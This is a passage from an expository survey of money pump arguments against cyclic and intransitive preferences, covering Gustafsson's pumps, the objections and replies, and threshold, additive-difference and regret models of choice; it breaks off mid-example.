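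The proof is by contradiction. Suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer. Then she is still rational when she reaches the second. If it were rational to refuse that one too, she would still be rational at the third offer and would take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is not rational, and she would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B when she could have had A−, which she prefers, so refusing the first offer is not rational either. The doubt that stopped the pump with repeated offers does not arise here.

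The method extends to a cycle of any length. The self-torturer prefers each setting to the one below it, but prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Suppose he is at 0 and the exploiter offers to go away for a small fee. If he refuses, the exploiter offers setting 1,000 with all the money that comes with it, then 999 if he refuses that, and so on down to 1. At the last offer he would take 1 over 0. He would therefore take 2 rather than wait for 1, and 3 rather than wait for 2, and so on back to the second offer, where he would take 1,000 rather than wait for 999. So he pays the fee at the start, because he can see that he would otherwise end up at 1,000, which he likes less than 0.

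Gustafsson sets out what the argument assumes. In plain terms, the premises are:

1. **Margin.** Anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would still prefer it in some slightly worse version.
2. **Foresight.** A rational agent predicts their later choices and allows for them, at least at points they can reach without choosing irrationally.
3. **Separability.** Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
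4. **No paying for nothing.** It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept by walking away from every offer.
5. **Possibility.** Someone could actually make these offers in this order.
6. **No luck.** If a set of preferences would force a person to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

In the case as described, the woman also knows all the offers from the beginning, and her preferences stay the same throughout.

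Separability justifies the starting point of her reasoning. At the third offer she compares only C and A, so the fact that she refused two earlier offers cannot give her a reason to refuse this one. People who think she should adopt a plan and stick to it reject separability.

The premises about paying for nothing and about luck connect exploitation to irrationality. Gustafsson blames the preferences that put the woman in that position, not her decision to pay the cent, which is sensible given those preferences. On his view, it also doesn't matter that she may never meet such an exploiter, because whether a person is rational should not depend on the situations they happen to encounter. Rabinowicz, who invented one of these pumps and helped to invent the other, doubts this part of the argument. In 2000 he held that a person with cyclic preferences can be pumped despite foresight, but that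 this does not by itself show that the preferences are irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left the question open in their joint paper.

The argument's premises cover some slight cycles but not others. A cycle among very few options is still exploitable, since the exploiter needs only one cycle. The film-goer with a single misplaced answer among 45 could lose money over the three films concerned, even though she has a clear favourite among the ten. A defensible rule for choosing from all three films at once, such as the uncovered-choice rule, would not help her, because the pump never offers her all three together. A cycle that appears only occasionally can fall outside the argument. If the commuter's preferences change from day to day, the exploiter can't rely on them to last through the series.

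Two other designs avoid backward induction but have their own drawbacks. In Dougherty's (2014) *A Deluxe Money Pump*, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The exploiter offers to swap a unit of A for one of C, then a unit of C for one of B, then a unit of B plus a small payment for one of A. Each swap is an improvement for her whatever she does about the others, so she does not need to predict her later choices. If she accepts all three, she has what she started with, less the payment. But this works only for goods that come in interchangeable units and whose value does not depend on how many she already has. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that her present choice might affect how rationally she chooses later.

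The philosopher John Cantwell proposed a money pump with three starting branches. The agent will choose between A− and B on the first, between B− and C on the second, and between C− and A on the third. Whichever branch she takes, she pays for something she could have had for free on another. But it need not be what she started with. If she starts with A and ends with C−, she has gained by her own standards, and it is hard to say that anyone has exploited her.

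### The size of the loss

All these pumps can work even if the agent loses only one cent. Gustafsson cites Raymond Burros's 1974 complaint that a pump need only cause someone with cyclic preferences a negligible loss. Schick replied that any payment for something the agent could have kept is enough, and Gustafsson agrees.

Schick is right that the argument does not need a large loss, since if paying for nothing is irrational, paying even one cent for nothing is irrational. But Burros's complaint still matters to anyone who wants to know how bad a cycle is, because the argument does not distinguish minor cycles from serious ones. The café regular who would never pay more than ten cents to exchange one sandwich for another can lose at most ten cents in the Upfront Money Pump. She might reasonably admit that her preferences are cyclic but decide that removing the cycle is not worth the effort.

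Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that the loss need not stay small. In their Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter makes a much longer series of offers, and each costs one cent less than the one before:

- keep A and pay $1,000,000.02
- take B and pay $1,000,000.01
- take C and pay $1,000,000.00
- keep A and pay $999,999.99

The offers continue until the exploiter asks three cents for A, then two cents for B, then one cent for C. If the agent refuses every offer, she keeps A without paying.

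At the last offer, she would rather pay a cent for C than keep A. At the offer before that, she would rather pay two cents for B than one cent for C, and at the one before that, three cents for A than two for B. The same reasoning applies at each of the hundred million or so offers, so she accepts the first and pays over a million dollars for A, which she already had. Because accepting always ends the series, the result needs no stronger assumptions about her rationality than before.

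It does need a stronger assumption about her preferences. Whatever the price, she must prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when the preferred option costs one cent more. This is easy to accept for small sums. The café regular may well prefer a cheese sandwich at $5.02 to an egg sandwich at $5.01. It is less obvious at a million dollars, because someone facing ruin might care about saving a cent but not about which sandwich she gets. If her preferences stopped cycling once the price passed $20, the exploiter could get only about $20 from her.

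The assumption also makes the cycle much larger than it first appears. Once prices count as part of the options, a cycle among three sandwiches that persists at every price becomes a cycle through more than a hundred million combinations of sandwich and price. Someone can therefore have little at stake in each comparison and still be open to a very large loss. Whether they are depends on how far the cycle persists as the costs add up, and we can't infer that from a ten-cent limit on each exchange.

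### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

Mr. S.'s colleague prefers the full professorship to the associate post, and the associate post to the assistant post, but is indifferent between the full and the assistant professorship. Her preferences are intransitive but contain no cycle, and the Upfront Money Pump fails against her. If she starts with the full professorship, the third offer is to exchange it for the assistant post. Because she is indifferent between them, she need not accept, and the predictions that led to the payment no longer follow.

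One remedy is to worsen an option slightly so that her indifference becomes a preference. Suppose the full professorship pays $4,990 instead of $5,000. An extra $1,000 exactly made up for the assistant post's lower rank, so now that the gap is $1,010, she prefers the assistant post. If she preferred the full professorship to the associate post by more than $10, she still does. She therefore prefers the associate post to the assistant post, the assistant post to the lower-paid full professorship, and the lower-paid full professorship to the associate post. The Upfront Money Pump works on this cycle.

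Gustafsson admits that this may beg the question, because the step from "level with the full professorship" to "better than a slightly worse full professorship" assumes a limited form of transitivity. Someone might have no preference between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still have none when the trip to Boston costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that such a person is effectively in the same position as someone with a preferential gap, and he argues separately against such gaps.

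In 2010 he had proposed a different argument, which uses gambles. Let A, B and C be the full, associate and assistant posts, and suppose a wheel can stop on red, white or blue.

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

Between the first two gambles, the colleague prefers gamble 1 on red and white and is indifferent on blue. Under a dominance principle, she should prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some event that has a chance of happening. So she should prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. By the same reasoning, she should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1, which gives her a cycle of strict preferences that the exploiter can use.

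Fred's two lottery tickets had the same arrangement, and Baumann concluded from them that dominance needs amending. So the argument will persuade only those who think dominance is more secure than the colleague's intransitive preferences.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle but argues that it applies less widely than Gustafsson supposed. One difficulty is that the principle depends on the probabilities the agent herself assigns. An exploiter may build a fair wheel, but if the agent is certain that it will not stop on red, the outcomes on red give her no reason to prefer any gamble. Mongin discusses someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C. With only one strict preference, each gamble beats the next on only one colour, so ruling out a colour breaks the cycle. The colleague is more exposed because she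 has two strict preferences. Each gamble then beats the next on two colours, so the cycle survives if she rules out any one colour.

Mongin's deeper objection is that a person's preferences may depend on which event occurs. He imagines a climber who plans to climb Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa or Gran Paradiso in a year's time and does not know how fit he will be. If his fitness is excellent, all three will be equally dull, and if it is mediocre, all three will be equally horrendous. If it is fair, he will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between each of them and Monte Rosa. If his bets depend on these three levels of fitness instead of the three colours, the outcomes matter to him only in the "fair" column of the table, so he has one strict preference between gambles and no cycle.

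A wheel seems to help in this example, although Mongin doubts that it would, because the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness. If the bets depend on the wheel, there are nine combinations of colour and fitness. In every combination, the climber likes the climb he gets from each gamble in the cycle at least as much as the one he would get from the next, and in one combination he likes it more. If he thinks all nine are possible, dominance applies and the cycle returns. Mongin is right that an exploiter cannot use just any set of events, but the climber example does not show that no suitable set exists.

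### Why gaps need their own argument

Neither remedy works if there is a preferential gap between A and C. Making A slightly worse need not lead the agent to prefer C, because gaps can survive small changes. Dominance doesn't apply either, because one gamble would no longer be at least as good as the other on every colour.

The obvious money pump against gaps in preference is weak. Suppose a woman has an apple and can't compare it with an orange, even if a few cents are added to either. An exploiter offers to swap her apple for the orange, and then to swap it back for a cent. She has no preference against either trade, so she might make both and end up paying for her own apple. But she might equally keep the orange, in which case she hasn't been exploited. If she is cautious, she will refuse the first trade, since it might leave her with something worse than the apple and can't leave her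 with anything she prefers to it.

Gustafsson uses that caution to build a pump that works. She starts with the apple, and accepting any offer ends the series:

1. keep the apple and pay one cent
2. keep the apple and pay two cents
3. take the orange for free
4. take the orange and pay one cent

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the apple for free. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. At the third she should therefore take the free orange, because waiting might lead her to pay for it and can't get her anything she prefers. At the second she would choose between the apple less two cents and the orange, and she might again choose either. So at the first offer she pays one cent to avoid the risk of paying two.

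Unlike the argument against cycles, this argument assumes that a rational agent takes the precaution even when she knows how she will choose. If she always picks oranges when she can't decide, she can refuse the first two offers and take the orange for free. Gustafsson replies that this habit does not make it irrational to pick the apple, so by separability she still has to guard against picking it. Someone confident of her own habits may find this reply hard to accept.

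His full defence of transitivity depends on this argument, but his case against cycles does not. A person can prefer A to B and B to C while having a gap between A and C, which violates transitivity without forming a cycle.

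## Objections to the money pump and the replies

An agent with cyclic preferences who predicts her own choices by backward induction still pays the cent in the Upfront Money Pump. Because foresight alone does not protect her, critics have turned to the argument's other premises. Some reject separability, the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. Others accept that she would pay but deny that this counts against her preferences.

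### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, which means adopting a plan and keeping to it even when one would have chosen differently without it. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute woman plans to refuse to pay the cent, then to refuse B and C. She keeps to the plan and leaves with A and all her money.

At the third offer, only C and A remain, and she prefers C. Gustafsson asks how she can refuse the offer, and he finds a problem with every answer.

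She might choose against her preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because by "preference" he means her overall preference, which already takes account of everything she cares about. David Gauthier, another defender of planning, had suggested that she has a reason to do it because the plan leaves her better off, with A instead of the A− she would have ended up with otherwise. Gustafsson replies that this reason no longer applies by the third offer, because A− is no longer available and keeping to the plan means giving up C, which she prefers to A.

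Perhaps adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that by the third offer she likes A best. She then feels no temptation, but her preferences are no longer cyclic. Gustafsson thinks this supports the argument, since she had to give up her cyclic preferences to keep her money. He takes the same view of the finding that real people do not let anyone pump them indefinitely, because those who change their preferences to escape have learned the argument's lesson.

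A plan might instead bind her to follow it. Gustafsson doubts that making a plan is enough to do this, because people can break their plans. If she has a way to bind herself, as Odysseus did when his crew tied him to the mast, she has an option that the original series of offers did not include. The argument needs only one possible case in which she pays, so Gustafsson can also imagine one in which the drawbacks of binding herself outweigh the benefits to her.

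Finally, she might value keeping to her plans for its own sake. At the third offer, she would then prefer keeping A as planned to breaking the plan by taking C. Gustafsson considers this preference irrational, because merely having decided to do something gives her no reason to do it now. He admits that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which places no limits on what people may care about. This is his most contestable reply, because many people want to be the sort of person who does what they set out to do. He has to show that this is irrational, at least when the original reasons for the plan no longer hold.

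Gustafsson also discusses a milder policy, on which an agent keeps to a plan unless she prefers to break it. This does not help the coffee drinker, who prefers to break hers. But it would help someone with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange. She can plan to keep the apple, and because she never prefers the orange, she never wants to abandon the plan. Gustafsson answers that abandoning it would still not be irrational, so there is no guarantee that she will follow it.

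An agent with cyclic preferences therefore need not lose any money if she can commit herself to a plan. But she needs that commitment to avoid the loss, whereas someone with a transitive ranking of the three cups would never pay in this series, with or without a plan.

### Self-regulation

Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, defends a different policy, self-regulation. The woman first asks which of all the results she could end up with she would accept in a single choice among them. She then avoids, where she can, any move that might lead to a result she would not accept in that choice.

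In the Upfront Money Pump, the possible results are A, A−, B and C. Under the uncovered-choice rule, she would accept A, B or C but not A−, because A beats A− and everything that A− beats. So she refuses to pay the cent. At the next offer she takes B and leaves with two lumps of sugar and all her money. She prefers the cup she started with, but she has not paid for something she already had.

Gustafsson objects that the self-regulator has passed up A− to get B, although she prefers A− to B. He argues that his proof that refusing the first offer is irrational still applies to her. Ahmed answers that, rational or not, she has avoided exploitation. Gustafsson replies that this is beside the point, because the question is whether her preferences are rational. Ahmed also answers that she should work out where each move would lead, given her later choices, and judge the move by whether she would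 have accepted that result in a choice from everything available. Gustafsson says that this merely restates the policy. But his own proof also assumes something a self-regulator rejects, namely that once she knows refusal leads to B, she should simply compare B with A−.

*Rational choice* offers a reason to reject that step. It proposes that a person's choices are rational exactly when no series of choices could lead her to choose a result she would have rejected in a direct choice from everything available at the start. Others can show someone who fails this test that she is defeating her own aims, but they have no argument that would persuade someone who passes it to change.

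A person can fail the test without having cyclic preferences. Suppose a party guest always takes the larger of any two amounts of wine, but would choose exactly one glass if she could pick from none, one or two. The host will offer her a glass and then, if she accepts, a second. Once she has accepted the first she will accept the second, so she ends up with none or two, not the one she wanted. If she foresees this, she will be glad to let the host limit her to one.

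A person can also have cyclic preferences without having cause to complain about the result. The manuscript describes someone who prefers one volt of pain and $2 to nothing, two volts and $4 to one volt and $2, and nothing to two volts and $4. If they are offered one volt for $2 twice, they may end up with one volt or two, but they have no cause for complaint if they would have accepted either in a choice among all three results.

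By the same reasoning, the self-torturer can prefer each setting to the one below it when he compares just those two, and still refuse to advance at some point. To do this he must consider all the settings he can still reach instead of using backward induction, which would take him to the top of the dial.

Cubitt and Sugden (2001) show formally in *On money pumps* that behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They have to add further conditions to derive a consistent ranking.

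Gustafsson answers self-regulation more directly, with a pump designed to defeat it. The woman holds a ticket for a wheel that is equally likely to stop on red, white or blue, and the colour decides which cup she gets. The exploiter first offers to take one cent and leave her ticket unchanged. If she refuses, he waits until the wheel has stopped and then offers to exchange her cup for the one she prefers to it, for two cents. Suppose her preferences are strong enough that she would accept this second offer.

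| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket she holds | A | B | C |
| If she pays at the start | A less 1¢ | B less 1¢ | C less 1¢ |
| If she refuses, then accepts the exchange | C less 2¢ | A less 2¢ | B less 2¢ |

Whatever she does at the start, she expects to end up with an equal chance of each cup and less money. She would choose her original ticket over either result, but she cannot avoid both because of how she will choose later. Self-regulation requires her to avoid unacceptable results only where she can, so it no longer gives her a reason to refuse the first offer, and she accepts it, paying one cent to avoid paying two.

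This pump depends on the principle that a ticket is worse if it gives the same chances of the same cups but leaves her with less money. Baumann relied on a similar idea when he judged that Fred had no reason to prefer one of his lottery tickets to the other, so rejecting the principle is awkward for a defender of cycles. But the woman could compare the tickets colour by colour. On red she prefers C less two cents to A, and she likes the exchange on white and blue too. Judged this way, refusing the first offer improves her position. Gustafsson points out that the two ways of comparing gambles contradict each other when preferences are cyclic, so the woman cannot accept both.

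The case is also a problem for *Rational choice*, which extends its test to gambles in an appendix. The woman fails this test if, given a direct choice from everything available, she would reject both of the results she expects. The manuscript's defence of cycles would then not cover her.

### Letting the past count

Separability allows agents to remember past trades, though it can look like the assumption that they have no memory. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *a confusion about preference orderings*, lists among the pump's assumptions that past trades do not affect what the agent now prefers. The woman can still remember every offer and use those memories to predict the next one, but she can't treat an option that is gone as a reason for choosing between those that remain.

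Schick thought that an agent with cyclic preferences could refuse the last trade in the standard pump. At that point she holds B, and the exploiter offers her A− (A less a small payment). She normally prefers A− to B, but she might feel differently about paying for A when she could have kept it for free. Gustafsson replies that the lost chance to keep A is a sunk cost. It is irrational to pay for something one can keep for free, but A is no longer free, so paying for it need not be irrational.

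In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent still has A when the exploiter asks for the cent, so there is no sunk cost yet. Gustafsson replies that she knows she would give up A for B at the next offer, and should treat A as already lost. This is less convincing than the ordinary point about sunk costs, because she could keep A by refusing three times, and only her own later choices would prevent that. His reply works if she must take those choices as settled, but a resolute agent denies that she must.

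The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past does matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She has no preference about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson accepts that this is rational, but he explains it by the mother's concern for fairness. Giving the treat to Benjamin after Abigail had won would be unfair, and this unfairness is part of the outcome. The woman with the coffee could use the same defence only if having once been able to keep A for free made a similar difference to what she gets now, and Gustafsson thinks it makes no difference.

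An agent could also remember the options it has given up and never take anything worse than one of them. This rule works well for the person with a gap between apples and oranges. If she has swapped her apple for an orange, she will not pay a cent to swap back, because that would leave her with something worse than the apple she gave up. She has no preference against keeping the orange, so the rule does not require her to act against her preferences.

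With cyclic preferences the rule is harder to follow. It defeats the Upfront Money Pump, because the woman may not take B after refusing A−, or C after refusing B, so she keeps A. But at the last offer she has to turn down C even though she prefers it to A, as the resolute agent did. In the standard pump, the rule permits neither of her remaining options after the first two trades, because she has given up A, and both B and A− are worse than A.

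Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, argues that nobody can choose rationally without being able to remember the past and plan accordingly. On her account, Mr. S. should look back over his choices, notice the pattern and stop. But this gets rid of the cycle, so it offers no defence to someone who wants to keep it.

### One choice from the full menu

Plans, self-regulation and memory all help because the pump is a series of offers. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the series was unnecessary. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, reports that Gustafsson returned to the problem of choosing from all three contracts at once, where Mr. S. prefers another contract to whichever he takes. Neither foresight nor a plan can help him there. On this view, the money lost in the original story only illustrates this fault in his preferences.

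Levy objects that forcing Mr. S. to choose determines what he takes but not what he prefers among the three. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, staying at home to visiting Rome, and climbing to staying at home. Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go climbing. Offered all three, he can go to Rome and be content, because choosing Rome seems cultured.

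Maurice may not have a true cycle, since staying at home when he could have climbed is arguably a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Levy acknowledges this, but he thinks the point also applies to people whose preferences really are cyclic. Such a person may see an option differently when it has two alternatives than when it has one. Levy still calls them irrational, but he objects that neither version of the argument explains why.

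Levy's point is easier to accept about Maurice, who can say what the third option changes, than about the coffee drinker. She prefers one lump to two because she cannot taste the difference and wants less sugar, and a third cup on the counter does not affect either reason. If she takes two lumps from the full menu, she presumably still prefers one to two.

Piper objects instead that a single choice cannot contain a cycle. If Mr. S.'s choices determine his preferences, the contract he takes from the three is the one he most prefers. He could prefer another only because of choices he made earlier, and then the series of choices matters again. This follows if preferences are nothing more than what choices reveal, but not if a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way when comparing them, as Gustafsson holds. Mr. S. can have all three dispositions while he looks at the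 three contracts.

Regret is not always a sign of irrationality. Suppose a benefactor promises to pay someone any sum they name. Whatever sum they name, they would prefer a larger one, and there is nothing wrong with preferring more money. Gustafsson acknowledges that such cases arise when there are infinitely many options and each is worse than some other. Defenders of the single-menu argument must therefore limit it to finite menus. They can justify the limit by pointing out that a preference for more money always picks out a best option from a finite menu, whereas a cycle among three options leaves no best option on a menu of those three.

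### When nobody makes the offers

Few people ever meet someone who makes offers like these. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis on a related argument, the Dutch book, in which a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability accepts bets that together guarantee a loss. Lewis remarked that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can refuse to deal with them. He thought the bets mattered because they show that the person has two conflicting opinions about the value of the same transaction.

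The money pump can be read in the same two ways. If it is a warning about practical losses, it matters only to people who are likely to meet an exploiter and unable to walk away. Derek Parfit's point that cyclic preferences may also have good effects would then be relevant, since the benefits might outweigh the losses. If it is a way of showing inconsistency, it matters even if nobody ever pays. Gustafsson adopts this second reading and does not claim that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm.

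But the comparison with Lewis's bettor is imperfect, because the bettor gives one transaction two values, while the coffee drinker gives one answer about each of three different pairs of cups. Piper derives a contradiction by applying transitivity to the cycle, which implies that the drinker prefers both A to C and C to A. This shows that the drinker's preferences violate transitivity, which is not in dispute, but it cannot show someone who rejects transitivity that the preferences conflict with one another.

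Another possible explanation is that it is irrational to end up with one thing while preferring another that one could have had. This also begs the question, because anyone who chooses from a complete cycle must do exactly that. The principle already makes cycles irrational, so the pump adds nothing. It also counts too many choices as irrational. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers, each worth more than the last, in which a person who accepts them all must return the money and pay a penalty. Someone who likes money has to stop somewhere, and wherever they stop, they would have done better to accept one more offer.

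He therefore relies on the narrower premise that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept by refusing every offer. In the endless series, a person can avoid such a payment by refusing the first offer. A defender of cycles can also accept this premise, because A− is just A with less money. The pump therefore has an advantage over the single-menu argument, whose central premise is the one in dispute.

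Even so, it may be unclear who has made a mistake. Brian Hedden compares the agent at different times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people who each choose rationally both do worse than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson replies that the players do badly because they want different things. The coffee drinker has the same preferences throughout and knows what she has already chosen, so she should be able to cooperate with herself.

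Johanna Thoma questions whether one standard of success can support the whole argument. Backward induction suits a person who aims, at each moment, for the best result still available. But criticising her for ending up with less than she could have had at the start makes sense if her aims depend on the options she had at the start. Gustafsson sees no harm in using both standards, since they never conflict for people who follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. He takes a conflict for anyone else as further evidence that the person is irrational. But a critic who accepts only one of the standards will not see the conflict as a failure.

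A person with cyclic preferences may never be offered the trades in the money pump. In that case, the argument that her preferences are irrational depends on the premise that whether someone is rational can't be a matter of luck. If that premise is true, her preferences are irrational now, even though they have cost her nothing. If it is false, the pump shows only that she would lose money in a situation she is never in.

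## Models of agents who cycle only between close options

The coffee drinker who pays the exploiter has cyclic preferences over cups with one, two and three lumps of sugar. If the cups held one, three and five lumps instead, she could taste every difference, and she would rank them without a cycle as long as she still preferred the sweeter cup each time. Economists and psychologists have built several models of people like her, who rank options consistently when the options are far apart and have cycles only when they are close.

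### A threshold for noticing differences

Economists usually assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, point out that this implies virtually perfect powers of discrimination, since any difference in utility, however small, must produce a preference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption. In his model, which he called a semiorder, an agent has a threshold δ and prefers x to y exactly when

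u(x) > u(y) + δ.

If the two utilities differ by δ or less, the agent has no preference either way.

Strict preference remains transitive under this rule. If x is better than y by more than δ, and y is better than z by more than δ, then x is better than z by more than 2δ, so the agent prefers x to z. Lack of preference, however, is not transitive. Suppose for now that the coffee drinker cares only about taste, that u is the number of lumps, and that her threshold is one and a half lumps. She has no preference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but she prefers three to one. A classic example uses 401 cups of coffee with one to five lumps of sugar, each cup containing a hundredth of a lump more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but many people care about the difference between the first and the last.

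Luce calls the missing preference indifference, but by the small-improvement test it is more like a preferential gap, because adding a few grains of sugar to one cup does not create a preference. A drinker who follows only the threshold rule has no cyclic preferences. Like Mr. S.'s colleague, she is intransitive in a milder way.

The rule also limits which pairs of options she can lack a preference between. Suppose she prefers a to b and b to c. The utilities of a and c then differ by more than 2δ, so the utility of a fourth option can't be within δ of both. She must therefore have a strict preference between the fourth option and at least one of a and c. Someone who prefers one wine to a second and the second to a third, but can't rank some fourth wine against any of them, does not have a single fixed threshold.

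### From a threshold to a cycle

The drinker's preferences become cyclic if she chooses the cup with less sugar whenever she has no preference based on taste. She then prefers one lump to two and two to three because of this tie-break, and three to one because of the threshold rule alone.

Gustafsson traces examples of this kind to the economist Wallace Armstrong, who published one in 1939, and to Luce, who also used coffee and sugar. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) calls the combined rule a lexicographic semiorder, because dictionaries similarly order words by their second letter only when the first letters match. The employer who ignores small gaps in IQ and then looks at experience follows the same rule, and Tversky designed his experiments to detect when people use it.

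The tie-break can be reasonable, since less sugar is a real advantage and the drinker can't taste the difference of one lump. But she counts this advantage only when the cups taste the same to her. When she compares three lumps with one, she ignores the two lumps she would avoid by choosing the less sweet cup. If she assigned a fixed health harm to each lump and a fixed value to each degree of sweetness, and subtracted the harm from the value for every cup, she would have a utility function and no cycle. The cycle arises because she switches between considerations depending on how far apart the options are.

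### What choices can reveal about a threshold

Nobody can observe a threshold directly, which raises the question of what choices would count against the model. Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, considers a person who chooses x from a menu only if

u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y)

for every option y on that menu. The person need not choose the best option, but never chooses one that falls too far short of another. The threshold may vary from option to option, which makes this model more permissive than Luce's. It allows for a wine so hard to judge that the taster can't rank it against any of the others.

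Without further assumptions, any set of choices fits the model, because every option could have the same utility. Dziewulski therefore has the researcher list some improvements that the person would never pass over, such as the same drink with a dollar added. If someone picks x from a menu that contains an improved version of y, the choice reveals a strict preference for x over y. Dziewulski proves that, under mild technical conditions, the choices fit the model exactly when these revealed strict preferences contain no cycle.

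Suppose a man is offered either tea or coffee plus a dollar, and he takes the tea. This reveals that he strictly prefers tea to plain coffee. The next day he chooses plain coffee over tea. A perfect maximiser could not make both choices, because tea would need a higher utility than coffee on the first day and no higher utility on the second. If the man has a threshold, the second choice shows only that tea is not much better than coffee. But if on the second day he turns down tea plus a dollar and takes plain coffee, he also reveals a strict preference for coffee over tea, and no utilities and thresholds will fit his choices.

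A coffee drinker passes the same test if all we know is that she picks one lump over two, two over three, and three over one, because none of these choices involved an improved version of anything. She fails if she also pays a cent for each of these choices when the other cup is free. A free cup with two lumps is an improvement on the same cup at a cost of one cent, so by paying a cent for one lump when two lumps were free, she reveals that she strictly prefers one lump to two when both cost a cent. The other two payments reveal two more strict preferences, and the three form a cycle. The exploiter in the money pump relied on the same willingness to pay.

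An agent who pays a cent for each trade around a cycle might still pass a test of rationality if she doesn't notice a cent. Dziewulski allows the researcher to list only improvements above a certain size, an idea from the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, under which people notice a change in a light or a sound only when it exceeds a certain ratio. The researcher could then infer nothing about her preferences from the payments. But the more improvements the researcher treats as possibly unnoticed, the harder it becomes for any choices to fail the test.

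Some evidence supports allowing for such lapses. Dziewulski cites a 2020 experiment by the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck on stochastic dominance, the principle that one should choose the gamble that makes higher rewards more likely. Ninety per cent of the subjects said they wanted to follow the principle, and 85 per cent of those broke it at least once. Dziewulski infers that people's choices can be less sensitive than their real preferences, which he identifies with u. Someone who counts an inability to rank two drinks as part of a person's preferences would interpret u differently. Dziewulski grants that choices in his framework cannot distinguish intransitive indifference from incomplete preferences.

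### Weighing differences one attribute at a time

A threshold treats a difference as nothing until it reaches a certain size and then counts it in full. Tversky's more general theory, the additive difference model, also covers people who discount small differences gradually. To compare x with y, a person goes through three steps:

1. On each attribute i, find the difference in value between x and y, written dᵢ.
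2. Apply a weighing function φᵢ, which converts the difference into an advantage or a disadvantage.
3. Add the results, and prefer x if the sum is positive.

Each weighing function is continuous and increasing, so a larger difference always counts for more. It also gives equal gains and losses the same weight in opposite directions, so φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d). Fred's choice of lunch follows this pattern, with taste and money as the two attributes. The coffee drinker's rule is a limiting case, in which one weighing function stays at zero up to the threshold.

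Tversky contrasts this method with giving each option a total score and comparing the scores. He suggests that which method people use depends on how the options are presented. Voters are more likely to score candidates one by one if each candidate appears separately and explains a whole programme. They are more likely to compare the candidates on each issue and add up the differences if all the candidates discuss one issue at a time.

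Whether such a person can have a cycle depends on the weighing functions and on the number of attributes.

Preferences cannot cycle when there is only one attribute. The sum has a single term, which is positive exactly when x is better on that attribute, so the person ranks the options by it.

With two attributes, the preferences are transitive if and only if the two functions match after a change of unit. To see why matching is enough, suppose the functions are identical. The person prefers x when φ(d₁) + φ(d₂) > 0, that is, when φ(d₁) > φ(−d₂). Because φ is increasing, this holds exactly when d₁ > −d₂, or d₁ + d₂ > 0, so the person chooses as if by adding up plain values. Fred's functions do not match, because his taste differences count in proportion to their size and his money differences do not.

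With three or more attributes, the preferences are transitive if and only if every weighing function is linear, meaning that doubling a difference always doubles its weight. Identical functions, which are enough with two attributes, no longer guarantee transitivity. Suppose someone scores three flats for light, quiet and location, then compares them by squaring each difference in score and keeping its sign.

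| Flat | Light | Quiet | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Flat P is ahead of flat Q by 3 and 4 and behind by 5. Since 9 + 16 = 25, she is indifferent between them. Q is ahead of flat R by 4 and 3 and behind by 5, so she is indifferent between those two as well. But P is ahead of R by 7 twice and behind by 10, and 49 + 49 is less than 100, so she strictly prefers R to P. If P had scored 7.02 for light and Q 4.01, she would have preferred P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

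Tversky's proof generalises this example. Ties carry over only if, whenever two sets of differences each balance, their sums balance too, and with three attributes only linear functions have that property. The result applies to all the options that the attributes allow, so a person with slightly curved functions might never encounter the particular flats over which their preferences cycle. Tversky notes that an experimenter who doesn't know the shape of the functions might find it very hard to find the cycles.

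The result suggests that people can have cyclic preferences without overlooking anything. The coffee drinker ignores sugar intake in one comparison and taste in the other two. The flat hunter considers light, quiet and location in every comparison and always uses the same formula, but her preferences still form a cycle.

### Regret

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982 as an account of choice under uncertainty. When a person chooses one gamble over another, some outcomes will make her wish she had taken the other, and others will make her glad she did not. The theory assumes that she anticipates these feelings and that large regrets weigh more than in proportion to their size. In a simple form, she prefers X to Y when

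p₁φ(x₁ − y₁) + p₂φ(x₂ − y₂) + … > 0,

where each p is the probability of a state of the world, and x and y are what the two gambles are worth to her in that state. Mathematically this is Tversky's model with states in place of attributes. When there are only two equally likely states, the two weighing functions are the same, so no cycle is possible. With three states, any curve in φ can produce one.

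Take three equally likely states and three gambles.

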